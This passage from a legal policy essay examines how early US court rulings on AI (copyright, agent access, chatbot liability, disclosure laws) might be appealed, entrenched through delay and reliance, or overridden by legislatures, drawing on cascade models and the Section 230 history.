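| *Kadrey v. Meta*: the authors lacked evidence of market harm | Trial court, summary judgment | Narrow holding, broad dictum | An appeal, or any other judge | Low |
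| *Anthropic v. Department of Defense*: officials probably retaliated | Trial court, preliminary injunction | Narrow: unusual facts | The pending appeal | Low |
| *xAI v. Bonta*: the disclosure law probably stands | Trial court, injunction refused | Narrow: one company's challenge | The pending appeal | Low |
| *Garcia*: the speech defence failed for the time being | Trial court, motion to dismiss, then settlement | Narrow on speech | Any other judge may disagree | Low |

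It is hard to say how difficult *Amazon v. Perplexity* would be to undo, because the Ninth Circuit interpreted a statute at an early stage of the case. ZwillGen points out that the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the current record. Trial judges in the circuit must still take the court's reading of "access" seriously.

The settlements in *Garcia* and *Bartz* have kept those rulings weak as precedents, but they have also ruled out an appeal, the most direct way to correct them. In *U.S. Bancorp Mortgage v. Bonner Mall* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a settlement does not ordinarily justify erasing the judgment under appeal. *Raine* has produced no ruling on defective design to undo, and the outcome of *Musk v. OpenAI* depended on dates specific to that case.

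Reversing a ruling also may not undo what people did because of it. If a developer publishes a model's weights after a favourable decision, people will keep their copies even if an appeals court later reverses it. If a company stops recording where its training data came from, the records may be impossible to reconstruct even if a new rule requires them. A weak ruling that leads to an irreversible act may therefore matter more for safety than a binding one that leads only to payments.

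### When delay decides the case

Courts can also limit the available outcomes by deciding nothing. In May 2026, Wilf-Townsend argued that slow litigation had already tilted the copyright cases towards developers. By a count he cites, plaintiffs had filed 105 copyright suits against AI companies, and many were stuck on preliminary matters or waiting for discovery. Meanwhile, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest so much in AI in 2026 that, by his comparison, the total would rank 25th among countries by output, between Sweden and Argentina.

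In the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion. Over much the same period, the docket in the New York Times's case against OpenAI grew from entry 1,082, about Microsoft's output logs, to entry 1,266, about an expert's deposition. People who have built on an assumption about the law have what lawyers call reliance interests, meaning what they stand to lose if that assumption is wrong. Wilf-Townsend thinks a judge facing a close question will find it very hard to choose the answer that would damage a whole industry.

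He supports this claim about what influences judges with an argument rather than a measurement. A judge might rule for developers just because she finds training transformative. The largest payment so far fits his theory, since Anthropic faced damages for piracy and not for training. The ROSS ruling also fits, although it went against an AI company, because ROSS was defunct and the judges could rule against it without shutting anything down. ROSS tried to link its case to the wider industry by arguing that the government "heavily relies on AI models", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026), but it still lost.

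Judges can also find that developers infringed copyright without shutting down their models. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case whose approach courts also apply to copyright, the Supreme Court held that a winning plaintiff is not automatically entitled to an injunction. A judge could order payment instead, though statutory damages normally start at $750 a work, or $750 million for a million eligible works. Developers' reliance on early rulings should therefore affect the remedy more than whether they are found to have broken the law.

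Delay could harm safety most by making a remedy harder to order. A court can have a new model withdrawn with fairly little disruption. Three years later, hospitals and banks may depend on it, and switching it off would itself endanger people. The judge would then need much stronger evidence of danger than at the start.

Delay does not always favour developers. Wilf-Townsend notes that uncertainty about liability may keep companies from using AI in health care, even where it would help patients. He wants lawmakers to consider agency rules, clear safe harbours, independent auditors and faster court procedures, and judges to move more quickly. But faster rulings would often rest on less evidence, so they would need to be easy to revise.

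### Narrow rulings, appeals and disagreement

The usual advice to a judge facing new technology is to decide as little as possible, an approach known as judicial minimalism. Solow-Niederman recommends it for courts that reach an AI question first. She cites *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court limited police access to mobile-phone location records and repeated an old warning that courts should not "embarrass the future". The Perplexity panel followed much the same advice.

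In the cascade model, minimalism can keep later judges from learning what earlier judges thought. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider what happens when decision-makers can choose a middle option. Suppose the two sides of a case are one unit apart, a judge is 70% sure of her view, and the loss from a mistake is the square of its distance from the right answer. A full ruling has a 30% chance of being completely wrong, so its expected loss is 0.30. A ruling halfway between the sides is always half wrong, for a loss of 0.25. She therefore chooses the middle whichever way she leans, so later judges learn nothing about her view from the result and do the same. A narrow ruling helps later courts most when the judge explains which way she leans and why, even though that part of the opinion is nonbinding dictum.

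Solow-Niederman also asks whether a new rule should apply to past conduct. A judge who must apply it to the parties may prefer a rule that protects existing practices. If she could require developers to get licences only from now on, their earlier investments would weigh less in her decision. American courts seldom limit their rulings to the future, partly because the winning plaintiff would get nothing for the defendant's past conduct.

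Appeals correct some early errors quickly. Judge Chesney's injunction against Perplexity was formally in place for less than five months before the Ninth Circuit lifted it. But a litigant that expects to face similar cases and fears a bad precedent can settle before an appeals court rules.

Disagreement between regional appeals courts, called a circuit split, gives the Supreme Court a reason to step in. Wilf-Townsend expects the justices to avoid AI copyright cases unless there is a meaningful split or a lower court threatens the industry's finances. The Third Circuit's narrow wording in ROSS, which keeps the decision from governing chatbots, may unintentionally make the Supreme Court less likely to settle the question. If the Second Circuit eventually rules for OpenAI, it can say that ROSS was a different kind of case, and the two decisions will not conflict.

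How well courts correct early rulings over time is uncertain. *The Evolution of Precedent* presents a mathematical model of appellate judging in which judges have personal biases and changing precedent takes effort. Judges can overrule an earlier decision or distinguish it by pointing to a new fact that matters. In the model, the law reaches the most efficient rule only under very special circumstances, though it improves on average under more plausible ones. Gradual improvement is less reassuring for AI than for contract disputes that recur for a century, because developers replace AI models every few months.

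### When a legislature steps in

Congress can undo an early technology ruling within months. A New York trial judge decided *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* in May 1995, and Section 230 became law in February 1996. The committee report on the final bill named the case as one Congress meant to overrule. The ruling was easy to undo because it came from a trial court, online companies disliked it, and hardly anyone had built a business on it. Congress was also already rewriting telecommunications law, so the fix did not need its own bill.

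*Zeran v. AOL* (1997) read Section 230 broadly. That reading still stands, and companies have built services around it. By the time its critics gained influence, changing it would have threatened some of the largest companies in the country and many small ones. Congress passed a significant exception for sex trafficking in 2018 but left the central reading alone. Later judges may have followed *Zeran* because they found it persuasive, not because they copied one another, but even a judge who doubted it would have had good reason to leave it in place.

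Most of the early AI rulings are still at the stage *Stratton Oakmont* had reached when Congress overrode it, and a legislature that dislikes one could act before companies and other courts come to rely on it. Congress could define "access" to cover a developer that directs an agent, require training records however Judge Stein rules on fair use, or exclude chatbots from Section 230. A state legislature could declare that a chatbot is a product. Safety advocates may not have the votes for any of these laws, but no court ruling would prevent a legislature from passing them.

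An ordinary statute cannot override a constitutional ruling. For that reason, the Supreme Court is somewhat more willing to reconsider its constitutional precedents than its interpretations of statutes, though it may take decades to do so. If xAI wins a broad right not to describe its training data, neither California nor Congress could reimpose that duty by passing the same law again. They would have to write a narrower law and persuade a court that it was different enough to uphold.
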